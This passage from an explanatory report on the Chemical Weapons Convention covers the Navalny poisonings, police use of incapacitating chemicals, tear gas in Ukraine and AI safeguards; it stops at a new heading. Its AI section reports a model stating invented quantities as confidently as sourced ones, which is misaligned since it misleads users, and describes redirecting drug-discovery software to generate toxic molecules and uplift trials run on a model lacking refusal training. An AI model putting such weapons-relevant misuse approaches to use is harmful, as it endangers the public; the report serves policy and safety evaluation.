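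At Germany's request, an OPCW team took its own samples of his blood and urine. OPCW-designated laboratories found biomarkers, the traces a chemical leaves in the body, of a substance that blocks the same enzyme as sarin. The OPCW (2020) reported that the biomarkers had "similar structural characteristics" to the chemicals in entries 1.A.14 and 1.A.15, but that the substance was not in the Annex. The poisoning was still illegal, because trying to kill a politician is not a purpose the Convention permits.

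The OPCW kept the details of the biomarkers in a classified report. This secrecy makes the agent harder to add to the schedules, unless states describe a broad family of chemicals that covers it without identifying it, an approach they used in 2019.

Russia said that its own medical tests had found no poison. In a note to the OPCW, Russia (2021) asked when and how a substance "not included in the Annex on Chemicals" had entered Navalny's samples, and stressed that German chemists had detected it outside Russia. The ban applies whether or not a chemical is listed. The objection about location is slightly stronger, since the OPCW also took its samples in Germany. But Navalny was already ill when he left Russia, and the OPCW's results agreed with Germany's. These results are strong evidence that he had been exposed to a nerve agent, though they do not identify the poisoner.

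In October 2021, 45 states parties put formal questions to Russia under Article IX, the same article that provides for challenge inspections. Russia replied with questions of its own. The US government's *Condition 10(C) Report* says Russia did not answer in substance and that the 45 states sent a second note on 5 November. Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* describes two steps that dissatisfied states can take next, neither of which gives anyone the right to enter a Russian laboratory. They can have the Director-General appoint a group of experts from the Secretariat to examine the available information, and then call for a special session of the Executive Council.

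### Epibatidine and Navalny's death

Navalny died in an Arctic penal colony in 2024, and Russia said he had died of natural causes. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from him. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) cites a report by The Insider, an investigative news site, that the samples were smuggled out of Russia.

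The five governments were more certain that the toxin was present than that poisoning killed Navalny. According to the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), the analyses "conclusively confirmed" the toxin's presence. The governments judged it "highly likely" that poisoning caused his death, based on the toxin's effects and the reported symptoms. They blamed Russia because the toxin does not occur there naturally and Navalny was in a Russian prison when he died.

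Agreement between several national laboratories makes an analytical mistake unlikely. The samples' chain of custody is harder for outsiders to judge, because no OPCW team collected them, whereas one collected the 2020 samples. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a harder line on Russia, urged the five governments to request an OPCW technical assistance visit to verify their claims.

The argument from nature is also not decisive, because the toxin could have come from a laboratory almost anywhere. The OPCW Director-General told the Council in March 2026 that laboratories had been able to synthesise epibatidine since the 1990s, when researchers hoped it would lead to new painkillers. They gave up because the margin between a useful dose and a harmful one was too small. The possibility of synthesis does not innocently explain why the toxin was found in a prisoner, and the Czech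 Republic (2026) told the Council that no plausible innocent explanation exists.

Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, dismissed the charges as "absurd insinuations" and said Russia was ready for an expert discussion based on facts, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports that Russia also argued that epibatidine is outside the Convention and the OPCW therefore cannot consider it.

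That argument is wrong, since the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical includes natural poisons. The Director-General replied to the five governments on 2 March that the treaty prohibits using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity, whether the chemical comes from an animal or a laboratory. He added that the Biological Weapons Convention could also apply.

The five governments sent Russia formal questions under Article IX on 5 March, and Russia answered on 13 March. The Council kept the matter open, according to OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). France wrote again in May. In July the European Union sanctioned six Russians whom it linked to the development of chemical weapons, including epibatidine, according to *ЄС продовжив санкційний механізм щодо застосування хімічної зброї до 2031 року* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше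 ТВ.

The case also led the Secretariat to draft a decision to set up a network of laboratories for analysing toxins. In October the British government told the Council that this would help the OPCW identify toxins quickly, according to the FCDO. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* records that by late November the Council had unanimously backed a decision to strengthen this capacity. Such a network would let laboratories outside an accusing government's control check its results, but it would not have given anyone access to Navalny's body while Russia held it.

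### Drugs as police weapons

Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, and Article II does not list the chemicals police may use. A government could therefore claim that its police are allowed to use something much stronger than tear gas, such as a drug that makes people unconscious.

Russia used chemicals of this kind in October 2002, when armed attackers held an audience hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka Theatre. Special forces ended the siege and freed hostages by releasing an aerosol of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, but 125 people died from the chemicals' effects. The Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* calls it the only large-scale use of this kind to date.

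The Scientific Advisory Board later explained that such chemicals are not riot control agents because they act mainly on the brain and spinal cord, and their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation of the senses. The Board also warned that the safety margin can be very low when people inhale these chemicals as an aerosol. The cloud spreads unevenly, people differ in how strongly they react, and the police want the chemical to work quickly. Nobody can adjust the dose for each person in a full theatre, as an anaesthetist does for a single patient.

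On 1 December 2021 the Conference adopted OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which relies on Article II's condition on types and quantities. The Conference decided that aerosolised use of these chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Police can therefore no longer justify filling grenades with them as law enforcement, and munitions specifically designed to release them are chemical weapons.

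The decision covers only aerosols and does not affect medicine, research or other permitted purposes. Because it rests on current science, it calls on the Board to keep reviewing the subject.

Australia, Switzerland and the United States initiated the decision, and 52 states sponsored it. The *Condition 10(C) Report* says the American effort was partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. The Conference adopted the decision by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. China and Russia were among the states that voted against it.

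Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision ran counter to the Convention and did not specify which chemicals it covered. According to TASS, he said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other fields. That number is a good reason not to schedule them all, but a weak reason to reject this decision, which restricts only what police may spray at people and does not affect farmers or drug companies. The lack of a list could still cause disputes over a chemical that irritates the eyes and also affects the brain.

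His legal complaint is harder to dismiss. A single negative vote can defeat an amendment to Article II, whereas the Conference can adopt an understanding by a two-thirds majority, so opponents can argue that the sponsors narrowed a permitted purpose without amending the treaty. The sponsors answer that the Conference was applying the treaty's existing condition on types and quantities, and that Article VIII lets it decide any question the Council brings to it. Their reading fits the text better, because that condition would mean little if every chemical a police force chose were acceptable. But the vote is a weaker basis for future governments to rely on than a consensus would have been, particularly in a dispute with Russia.

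### Tear gas in Ukraine

A riot control agent is an unscheduled chemical that quickly irritates or disables people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use it against a crowd, but Article I forbids its use "as a method of warfare". Each state must tell the OPCW which chemicals it holds for riot control, but need not say how much.

Tear gas rarely kills by itself, but it can make other weapons deadlier on a battlefield. Western intelligence agencies found that Russian forces used tear gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of trenches and then fired on them in the open, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

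In May 2024 the OPCW considered the accusations Russia and Ukraine had made against each other "insufficiently substantiated". Ukraine then asked for technical assistance visits and gave the visiting teams grenades, soil and grass it had collected. The first report, in November 2024, covered a grenade attack on a trench near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, on 20 September. Two laboratories working separately found CS in the grenade and in soil from a dark splatter beside it (OPCW, 2024). The second visit covered three incidents in October 2024, and the third covered one in February 2025. The Director-General has said the reports confirm CS in several instances.

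The OPCW teams did not try to establish who had dropped the grenades. Russia attacked their reports, alleging "discrepancies" and questioning whether anyone could have tampered with the samples, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. The concern about tampering deserves some weight because the samples were in Ukrainian custody before the OPCW received them. Ukraine says its officials followed the required procedures for recording who held each item. The teams also interviewed witnesses and examined documents, so they did not depend on the samples alone.

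On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published a national investigation, conducted with OPCW help, that identified the attackers at Illinka as Russian. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that the investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel which they say shows a drone dropping the grenade on Ukrainian troops. According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, they also traced the type of grenade to a Russian state defence company that mass-produces it, and from there through a military arsenal to units at the front.

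The video and supply-chain evidence make the case against Russia much stronger than the laboratory results could alone. The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards, but it did not make the finding itself. Because Ukraine is a party to the war, a sceptical government can still ask for a neutral investigator.

Ukraine also says it has documented more than 14,000 attacks with such munitions since 2022, about 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care. The OPCW's three reports cover five incidents. Ukraine's total rests on its own records and may be roughly right, but the army often did not know which gas it was recording. A Ukrainian officer told The Kyiv Independent (*UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*) that in one month in autumn 2024 the army identified the chemical in only 15 of 323 cases.

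Russia denies using banned chemicals and accuses Ukraine of using them. Nebenzia (2024), in *The continued use of toxic chemicals by Ukrainian armed formations*, a letter to the United Nations, alleges that Ukrainian forces used scheduled chemicals as well as riot control agents. Ukraine rejects the allegation. Russia requested its own technical assistance visit in July 2025, and in March 2026 the Secretariat was still discussing the visit's legal and technical terms with Russia. The Russian claims have therefore been independently tested less than the Ukrainian ones, but this is not evidence that they are false.

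On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. The Secretariat cannot do this on its existing authority. The Director-General explained in March that the Conference's 2018 instruction to name attackers covers only Syria, and that the OPCW's governing bodies would have to decide on any other country case by case. Russia would have no vote in the Council on such a decision because it failed to regain a seat on 24 November, winning 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*.

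### The allegations about Sudan

Investigators have done much less to test the allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war. Chad, Mauritania and Benin asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX. The Council noted their requests and Sudan's replies in July 2025 and has kept the matter open since. In March 2026 the United Kingdom (2026) called on Sudan to release the findings of its national investigation without delay. In November the United Kingdom was still asking Sudan to complete the investigation, and referred to reports of "more systematic use".

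The British government itself qualifies the allegations with the words "if substantiated". Ukraine invited the OPCW to examine attacks on its own soldiers, whereas Sudan's government is itself investigating allegations that other governments have asked it to explain, and has little incentive to publish an unwelcome result. Without independently analysed samples or a published inquiry, outsiders cannot confirm or dismiss the allegations.

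### What each remedy would cost

Extending the schedules would help most with the nerve agent from 2020. An entry would probably cost industry little, but it would make information about the agent public. It would also take time, as the 2019 additions took almost 20 months from the first proposal to entry into force.

Listing is less attractive for the other chemicals. Epibatidine has no profitable medical use, so listing it would burden few companies. But if states listed each toxin after someone had used it, they would support Russia's mistaken view that the treaty doesn't cover unlisted toxins. Listing thousands of drugs that act on the brain would subject hospitals and manufacturers to controls meant for weapons. Listing CS would not strengthen the existing ban on its use in war. It would also raise doubts about lawful police use, because CS would no longer meet the treaty's definition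 of a riot control agent.

Clarifying the purpose rule places almost no burden on industry and reveals no chemical structures, but it is politically difficult. Switzerland described the 2021 decision as the result of years of work, and the decision still divided the Conference. A clarification is useful when a government admits what it did and claims that the treaty allows it, as Russia could over the theatre siege. It does little when the government denies the act. In Ukraine, both sides accept that soldiers may not use tear gas as a weapon, but they disagree about who has done so.

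Better detection addresses that kind of dispute, but it costs the most. Ukraine's army said in 2024 that it lacked hundreds of advanced detectors, which cost between $100,000 and $600,000 each. At those prices, two hundred would cost $20 million to $120 million. By March 2026, the OPCW's trust fund for protecting Ukraine against chemical attacks had received €8.2 million in total. Detectors at the front mainly help soldiers choose protection. Evidence that other governments will accept also requires careful sampling and trusted laboratories.

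Laboratories also need samples. The announcement about epibatidine came two years after Navalny's death, and the samples reportedly had to leave Russia in secret. The OPCW has had samples from Ukraine since 2024 but lacks the authority to name the attacker. Granting that authority would cost much less than the detectors, but states parties would have to agree to it.

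## How scientific advisers test whether the schedules still fit

The Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) advises the OPCW on how developments in science affect the Convention, including whether the schedules still list the right chemicals. Its members are independent experts, and their advice is not binding. Governments have declined to follow some of it for decades, and they added the Novichoks to Schedule 1 only after an attack.

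### How a question reaches the Board

The Director-General set up the Board under Article VIII so that he could give the Conference and the Executive Council specialised advice. He can put a question to it at any time. In 2016, for example, the Board answered one about how long samples from an investigation remain usable, and Timperley and Forman published the answer so that other laboratories could use it. The Board has 25 scientists, according to their article. For a subject that needs more expertise, the Director-General can appoint a temporary working group that includes experts from outside the Board. He created one on artificial intelligence (AI) on the Board's recommendation, according to OPCW (2025).

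The Board also reviews the science before each review conference, a special session held every five years in which states parties examine how the treaty is working. Its latest three reviews, OPCW (2012), OPCW (2018) and OPCW (2023), are all titled *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology*. For the 2023 review, the Board drew on 21 meetings and workshops and 227 presentations.

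The Board's advice is not binding. In his response to the 2023 review, the Director-General described it as something that states parties "may wish to take into account". Governments can also have their own experts examine the Board's work. The OPCW records that the 2008 review conference asked the Council to arrange a meeting of government experts for this purpose.

### What became of the Board's advice

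The table lists the Board's main advice on which chemicals and plants the Convention's controls should cover.

| Subject | Advice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Salts of scheduled chemicals | Treat them like the parent chemical (1998, repeated in 2012 and 2018) | Government experts did not support this in 2000 or 2004 |
| Isotopic and mirror-image forms | Treat them like the parent chemical (2016) | The Board was still recommending this in 2018 |
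| Schedule 1 chemicals that form as by-products | States should check whether this happens in their industries (2012) | The OPCW introduced a procedure for inspections in 2015 |
| Riot control agents | 17 chemicals meet the treaty's definition (2014, confirmed in 2017) | The OPCW gave states the list as a reference for declarations |
| Chemicals made by living organisms | Count this as production "by synthesis" (2012) | The Board was still recommending this in 2018 |
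| Chemicals that act on the central nervous system | The technical discussion is exhausted and the issue is one of policy (2018) | The Conference ruled out aerosol use by police in 2021 |
| The schedules as a whole | Consider a review (2018) | The Conference added four entries to Schedule 1 in 2019 |

The OPCW's staff could act on the advice about by-products and riot control agents on their own, by writing a procedure and circulating a list. The advice on salts and biological production would have given companies new duties, so governments had to agree to it, and it stalled at that stage.

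The oldest dispute is over salts. Some entries expressly include them, while others do not mention them. In 1998, a majority of the Board concluded that there was no scientific reason for the difference. Government experts who met in 2000 did not support this view, and the 2003 review conference encouraged the Council to put the matter on its list of unresolved issues. A second meeting of experts in 2004 did not support the majority's view either.

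Governments had some reason to hesitate. In 2011 the OPCW's staff studied what would happen if the schedules covered all salts, and found that the largest effect would be on Schedule 3. Industry widely uses salts of triethanolamine and hydrogen cyanide, so many more companies might have to report. This objection is much weaker for Schedule 1, where the staff found only modest production of one nitrogen mustard salt, as a cancer medicine, and very small amounts of saxitoxin salts for test kits. States could have accepted the Board's advice for Schedule 1 alone with little extra burden.

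Because of this ambiguity, a search by registry number would miss a form of saxitoxin that a state once weaponized on a small scale. The number in Schedule 1 belongs to one form of the toxin, but the weaponized form was a salt with a different number. The Board thinks that Schedule 1 should cover this salt and that states should declare all the other salts too.

Isotopic forms raise the same problem, though industry has even less at stake. The Board argued that every ordinary sample of a chemical already contains a few molecules with heavier atoms, and nobody thinks this removes the sample from a schedule, so a sample with more of them should be treated the same way. Mirror-image forms can differ in how strongly they affect the body, but the Board noted that all of them can be used to do harm. Both kinds of variant are expensive and are used mostly by research laboratories, so a clear rule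 would add few declarations.

### Biological production and toxins

Part IX of the Verification Annex covers plants that make organic chemicals "by synthesis". Microbes and enzymes can now make many of the same products, and states parties have disagreed about whether these processes count as synthesis. In 2012 the Board said that any process designed to form a chemical substance is synthesis. By 2018 companies had scaled up biological processes enough that the Board thought their output should be declarable.

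Under the simple answer, a distillery that makes more than 200 tonnes of ethanol a year by fermentation would seem to need a declaration, because ethanol is a discrete organic chemical, even though the plant is of no obvious interest to a weapons inspector. The Board recognised this difficulty and advised states to assess how relevant such plants are, then decide whether to exempt some kinds or change the thresholds.

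The Board was also concerned about some factories that make very potent medicines in small amounts. Their safety equipment can resemble that of a Schedule 1 facility, yet their output may be too low to declare, so the Board wanted a review of the thresholds for these plants. Together with the advice on exemptions, this would base Part IX less on tonnage and more on risk. Inspectors would be sent to more useful places, but governments would have to agree on what makes a plant risky, whereas they can all read tonnage from a company's records.

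The Board has mostly recommended improving laboratories' ability to identify toxins rather than adding more toxins to the schedules. In 2012 it reconsidered whether ricin and saxitoxin belonged on Schedule 1 and found that both still did. It also asked states to relax the 30-day notice rule for sending tiny samples abroad, because the rule had hampered an international exercise in detecting ricin. In 2018 it recommended choosing a priority set of other toxins for which laboratories should develop tests. In 2023 it urged the OPCW to work with laboratories that can identify toxins beyond the two scheduled ones.

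The Council backed a decision to strengthen this capacity only in 2026, after the epibatidine case. The Board had identified the weakness eight years earlier, and a network built then might have been ready to check the five governments' results.

### What the Board could know about the Novichoks

The Novichoks are the hardest test of the Board's usefulness, because people outside it knew of a weapon missing from the schedules. Between 2011 and 2013 the Board considered reports of these agents and found too little peer-reviewed information to assess them. As the Board's chair, Mogl (2013) repeated this to states parties in *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* and made no specific recommendation to review or amend the schedules. The Board held that the general-purpose criterion covered every possible agent anyway.

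The Board moved quickly once there was evidence. On 3 July 2018, four months after the Salisbury attack, it advised considering changes to the schedules.

The Board does not deserve blame for waiting. Requiring peer-reviewed evidence protects the schedules from rumours, such as the unsupported claim that the formaldoximes were Novichoks. But it also means the Board can learn almost nothing about secret programmes, whose chemists do not publish. The Board could have done better only if one of the Western governments that knew about the Soviet work had shared its information, perhaps in confidence.

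In April 2018, after the attack but before its advice on the new agents, the Board published its most critical assessment of the schedules. Everything on Schedule 1 had been public knowledge for more than 35 years. The Board warned that the OPCW "could be caught by surprise" if states listed chemicals there only after someone had made them into weapons, or when they were highly toxic and had no legitimate use. It recommended considering a review of whether each chemical was on the right schedule and whether any should be added or removed.

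It also questioned whether anyone could accurately monitor Schedule 3 chemicals that industry makes in quantities above 100,000 tonnes a year. At a plant of that size, a measuring error of 0.1 per cent is 100 tonnes, more than three times the declaration threshold.

The 2019 decision dealt with the nerve agents but left the wider review undone. In its 2023 advice on chemicals, the Board did not repeat the call for that review. It was more worried about the newly listed chemicals, because it still lacked data on their physical properties, how they break down, what traces they leave in the body, which protective equipment works and how doctors should treat victims. Listing the Novichoks in Schedule 1 requires states to declare any they make, but not to share what they have learned about them.

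### Software that proposes new molecules

The Board has grown more worried about being surprised by new poisons as computing has advanced. In 2012 the concern was that drug companies, which had screened millions of compounds, might have prototypes of new poisons in their databases. The Board was not alarmed, because companies did most of this screening in test tubes, where results may not reflect what happens in a living body, and because turning a newly found poison into a weapon would take a major secret programme.

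Ten years later, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) described an experiment that made the concern more concrete. A small American company used software that proposed new medicines and normally steered away from toxic molecules. For a conference on new technology organised by Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute, the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 that it scored as likely to be dangerous. Some were known nerve agents, and many others were new to the researchers. They did not make or test any of them.

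The figure of 40,000 molecules is less striking than it sounds, because the schedule entries for sarin, tabun and VX together describe more than that, and anyone can write down many structures. The software's contribution was to rank the molecules by predicted harm, which could help a weapons programme decide where to start looking.

The ranking depended on predictions that nobody checked in a laboratory. The software rediscovered known agents, which suggests its predictions had some value, but this does not show how many of the new molecules would have been dangerous in practice. The experiment also left out most of the work of building a weapon, which includes making the chemical, keeping it from breaking down and finding a way to spread it.

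The Board held a workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022. In its 2023 report, it advised the OPCW to watch how easily and quickly people could discover new toxic compounds and work out how to make them. It also wanted the OPCW to use the same tools, for example to search for medical treatments.

### The working group on AI

The temporary working group on AI began a one-year mandate in January 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 states parties and were drawn from the Board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. They met in full three times, twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, and heard 26 presentations. OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) covers the last meeting, in September. The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March 2026 and contains 16 recommendations.

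One of its main findings is that AI already affects the parts of chemistry that matter most to the Convention. Programs can explore large numbers of possible molecules, predict their toxicity and other properties, and plan how to make the molecules. The group thought this could help the OPCW anticipate threats that the schedules do not cover. It also warned that the same programs could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a toxic chemical.

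Automated laboratories could extend this from design to production. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses each result to choose the next experiment. The group found these systems mainly in advanced research centres, but expected them to spread as companies sell modular equipment and remote access. They reduce the need for tacit skill, the practical knowledge that chemists acquire at the bench and find hard to write down. Lack of this skill has been an obstacle to people who want to misuse chemistry.

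The group also expected automation to change the signs by which outsiders recognise weapons work. An inspector at a conventional factory can look at its reactors, stores and air filters and question its staff. In a cloud laboratory, the person giving instructions may be in another country and may never touch a chemical. Such a laboratory would also fall below most of the Convention's thresholds because it handles small amounts.

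In 2012 the Board pointed out that anyone using small reactors to produce large quantities would still need raw materials, storage and equipment to process the product, all of which are hard to hide. In 2018 it added that, for small amounts, ordinary laboratory glassware is just as easy to conceal as a small reactor. Automation may therefore do more to widen the range of people who can attempt the work than to help an army hide production. Remote laboratories can also keep a record of each instruction, which a chemist working alone need not do.

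### What the group wants the OPCW to do

Several recommendations concern people the OPCW has rarely dealt with. The group wants it to keep a list of companies that sell software for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. The OPCW would tell these companies about the risks and encourage them to control access. It has no power over them, however, and open-source software may have no seller who can control its use. The Convention places duties on states, so binding rules would have to come from national law.

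The group also wants the OPCW to work with national experts on a list of warning signs that AI is being misused. Its examples include unusual patterns of questions to a synthesis program, anonymous access for sensitive questions, and purchases of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. Software companies and chemical suppliers, rather than inspectors, would see most of these signs. A curious student might also show some of them, so authorities would need to see several together before they could reasonably suspect anyone.

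Another recommendation is for the OPCW itself to explore AI tools that map the chemicals around known agents. The map would include their predicted toxicity and stability, and possible production methods that rely on uncontrolled chemicals. States could use it to learn about a gap in the schedules before anyone exploited it, a warning the Board could not give for the Novichoks. But the map would also show those gaps to anyone who obtained it, so a leak could do more harm than the listing of any single agent. Whether to make it depends on whether the OPCW can keep it secret while telling governments enough to act.

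The group's most practical recommendation is a system that turns old and new declarations, which governments submit in several languages, into searchable data, with a person checking each record. Software could then look for inconsistencies. This might help with the frequent discrepancies in trade figures, although it cannot correct those that arise because countries count differently.

None of the working group's 16 recommendations is to change the schedules. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss, the Board's secretary, and Mousannif, who was the group's vice-chair, explain that the group assessed the science and left political questions to the Director-General and states parties. In the short term, funding may matter more than politics, because the group wants the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, buy or build several systems and train its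 staff while the organisation is short of money.

### Can the lists keep up?

The Board wrote in 2018 that the Convention's broad scope already covers new chemicals, which supports the view that the schedules are adequate. The Board is right about the law, because even a poison newly designed by software is a chemical weapon if someone makes it to kill people. But the schedules also influence what governments declare and what laboratories prepare for. In 2012 the Board called it a weakness that inspectors had to send samples to outside laboratories to have them analysed for unlisted toxic chemicals.

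The Board's 2018 report supports those who want regular updates. OPCW (2022) shows that the Board later also heard a talk on expanding the schedules and using software to apply them. Updating works well for chemicals that have a known link with weapons and no civilian market, as in 2019. It works less well for other chemicals, because the procedure is slow and each new entry draws attention to the structures it describes. A regular review would at least oblige governments to explain why they were leaving an entry unchanged. It could also lead states to remove chemicals whose uses have changed or move them to another schedule, which states have never done.

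The schedules do not have to match the rate at which software proposes molecules, because a family entry covers its members before anyone thinks of them, and most proposed molecules will never be made. The third view, that lists cannot keep pace at all because a program can propose thousands of molecules in an afternoon, therefore compares the wrong speeds. The schedules' pace should be compared with the time it takes to develop a working weapon. AI and automation may shorten that time, but the working group gave no estimate of how much.

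The argument is stronger for a chemical with an entirely new core, which no family entry would cover. The better defence against such a chemical is a laboratory that can identify an unknown poison, together with the general-purpose criterion, which makes its use illegal. The OPCW's new database classes for unscheduled chemicals are a small step in that direction.

The evidence therefore favours regular but modest reviews of the schedules. These could settle old questions, such as the salts on Schedule 1, where the scientific case is clear and the burden is small. They would not catch every new agent, but a long list of speculative ones would burden industry and publicise dangerous ideas.

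### The 2028 review conference

Review conferences take place every five years, and the next is due in 2028. The Director-General customarily asks the Board for a report beforehand, and governments received the last three reports three to seven months before each conference. The Board has used its working groups' findings in earlier reports, so it will probably use those of the group on AI. Another group, on chemical forensics, was due to report in early 2026.

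By then the AI group's evidence will be more than two years old. Its members had warned that no single assessment could remain sufficient, and recommended continued monitoring by OPCW staff, meetings of experts or smaller groups within the Board. The conference could also ask again, as the Board did in 2018, whether each chemical is still on the right schedule. A government would still have to propose any change.

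## How AI developers separate weapons help from ordinary chemistry

The same general-purpose AI model may help a student with homework, a manufacturer with a faulty process and, unless safeguards prevent it, someone planning a poisoning. The OPCW's advisers have looked mainly at specialised software that designs molecules or plans how to make them, but a general-purpose model can also explain, plan and find mistakes in plain language. The companies that build the most capable models decide when to add safeguards by judging how much a model could help someone make a weapon, and their published thresholds do not name any chemicals.

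### Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it applies stronger safeguards. The table gives the thresholds of two American companies, as described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.

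| Threshold | Whom the model could help | What it could help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage, and use them |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | A well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of the world's few leading specialists | Develop and use new chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic harm |
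| OpenAI's "High" | Novices | Cause severe biological harm |

These thresholds are for severe or catastrophic harm. Helping someone commit a single murder with a nerve agent would probably fall below them.

OpenAI first applied the "High" classification in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. But its earlier models had been close, and it reasoned that a model could reach the threshold through a series of small improvements, none of which looked important by itself. It made the same precautionary decision for gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5.

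OpenAI's "High" designation covers biology and chemistry together. OpenAI mostly tests biology, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and applies the results to the whole category. The designation therefore does not establish that the model is dangerous in chemistry.

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, for the public with extra safeguards, and as Mythos 5, for selected partners with fewer safeguards. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had reached CB-1, so it treated the model as if it had. It judged the model to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

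The strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 came from plant biology. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without the model to test that estimate. Six teams are also too few to show how often a generalist could replace a specialist.

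The weaknesses that counted most against CB-2 were that the model rarely produced ideas reviewers considered new and sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

In its model summaries, Anthropic (2026) reached the same conclusion, CB-1 but not CB-2, for its later leading models, including Opus 5 in July 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Opus 5.5 later that month. It admitted "some uncertainty" about Mythos 5.1. In an outside review of that decision, MCNAIR noted that it depends heavily on tests with human participants. Such tests are more realistic than exam questions, but they are slow, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

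The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves developers to set their own thresholds. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. They must assess whether their most capable models could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to develop. They must also define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable and add safeguards to stay within them. The code has no list of chemicals and no separate threshold for chemical weapons.

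### How much models help with chemical weapons

Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's chance of completing a task. Measuring it requires a comparison group that works without the tool, and few developers have used one. *Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants, and that trial concerned biological weapons.

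Anthropic has since run a small trial on new chemical agents, described in the June 2026 system card. Seven chemists with PhDs used the model, and three others had only the internet. Each worked alone, and outside experts graded the results. The seven used an earlier version of the model that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so the trial measured what the model could do rather than how well its safeguards worked.

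Anthropic reports that the chemists with the model did significantly better than those without it, and that the uplift was mostly "moderate". Their plans looked plausible on paper, and some relied on unscheduled chemicals and uncontrolled ingredients. But the model could not solve the problems of producing larger amounts, and nobody had tested the plans' physical assumptions.

This is the most direct evidence on chemical uplift in these system cards, but it is weak. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result. Anthropic did not publish the scores, so readers cannot judge the size of the difference. Anthropic calls the participants non-experts, presumably because they did not specialise in weapons, but all ten had far more training than the people described in CB-1 and could notice wrong answers that a beginner would follow.

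Anthropic also asked specialists to probe the model without a comparison group. They rated its help with chemical weapons at or near a specialist's level in a few areas, and higher than the median rating for biology. They also found errors in arithmetic and in the notation for molecular structures. The model stated invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones, so users had to recalculate each one to find the mistakes. The model was more useful to users with more expertise, which suggests that in 2026 it was more likely to speed up trained chemists' work than to replace them.

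The best-designed trial of uplift is in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. They then did real laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

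This result is not a finding about chemical weapons. Keeping cells alive requires different skills from running a chemical reaction, so failure at one does not predict failure at the other. Someone seeking mass casualties with a chemical has to make and spread much more material, because a chemical, unlike a virus, cannot multiply after its release. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are much less capable than those of late 2026.

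In chemistry too, good written answers probably do not guarantee success in the laboratory. A chemical version of the trial could measure practical uplift using harmless reactions that need similar skills. Until someone runs one, developers must infer chemical uplift from written plans, expert opinion and results from biology. All of Anthropic's automated tests for CB-1 and CB-2 in the June 2026 card were biological.

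### Removing hazardous texts from training data

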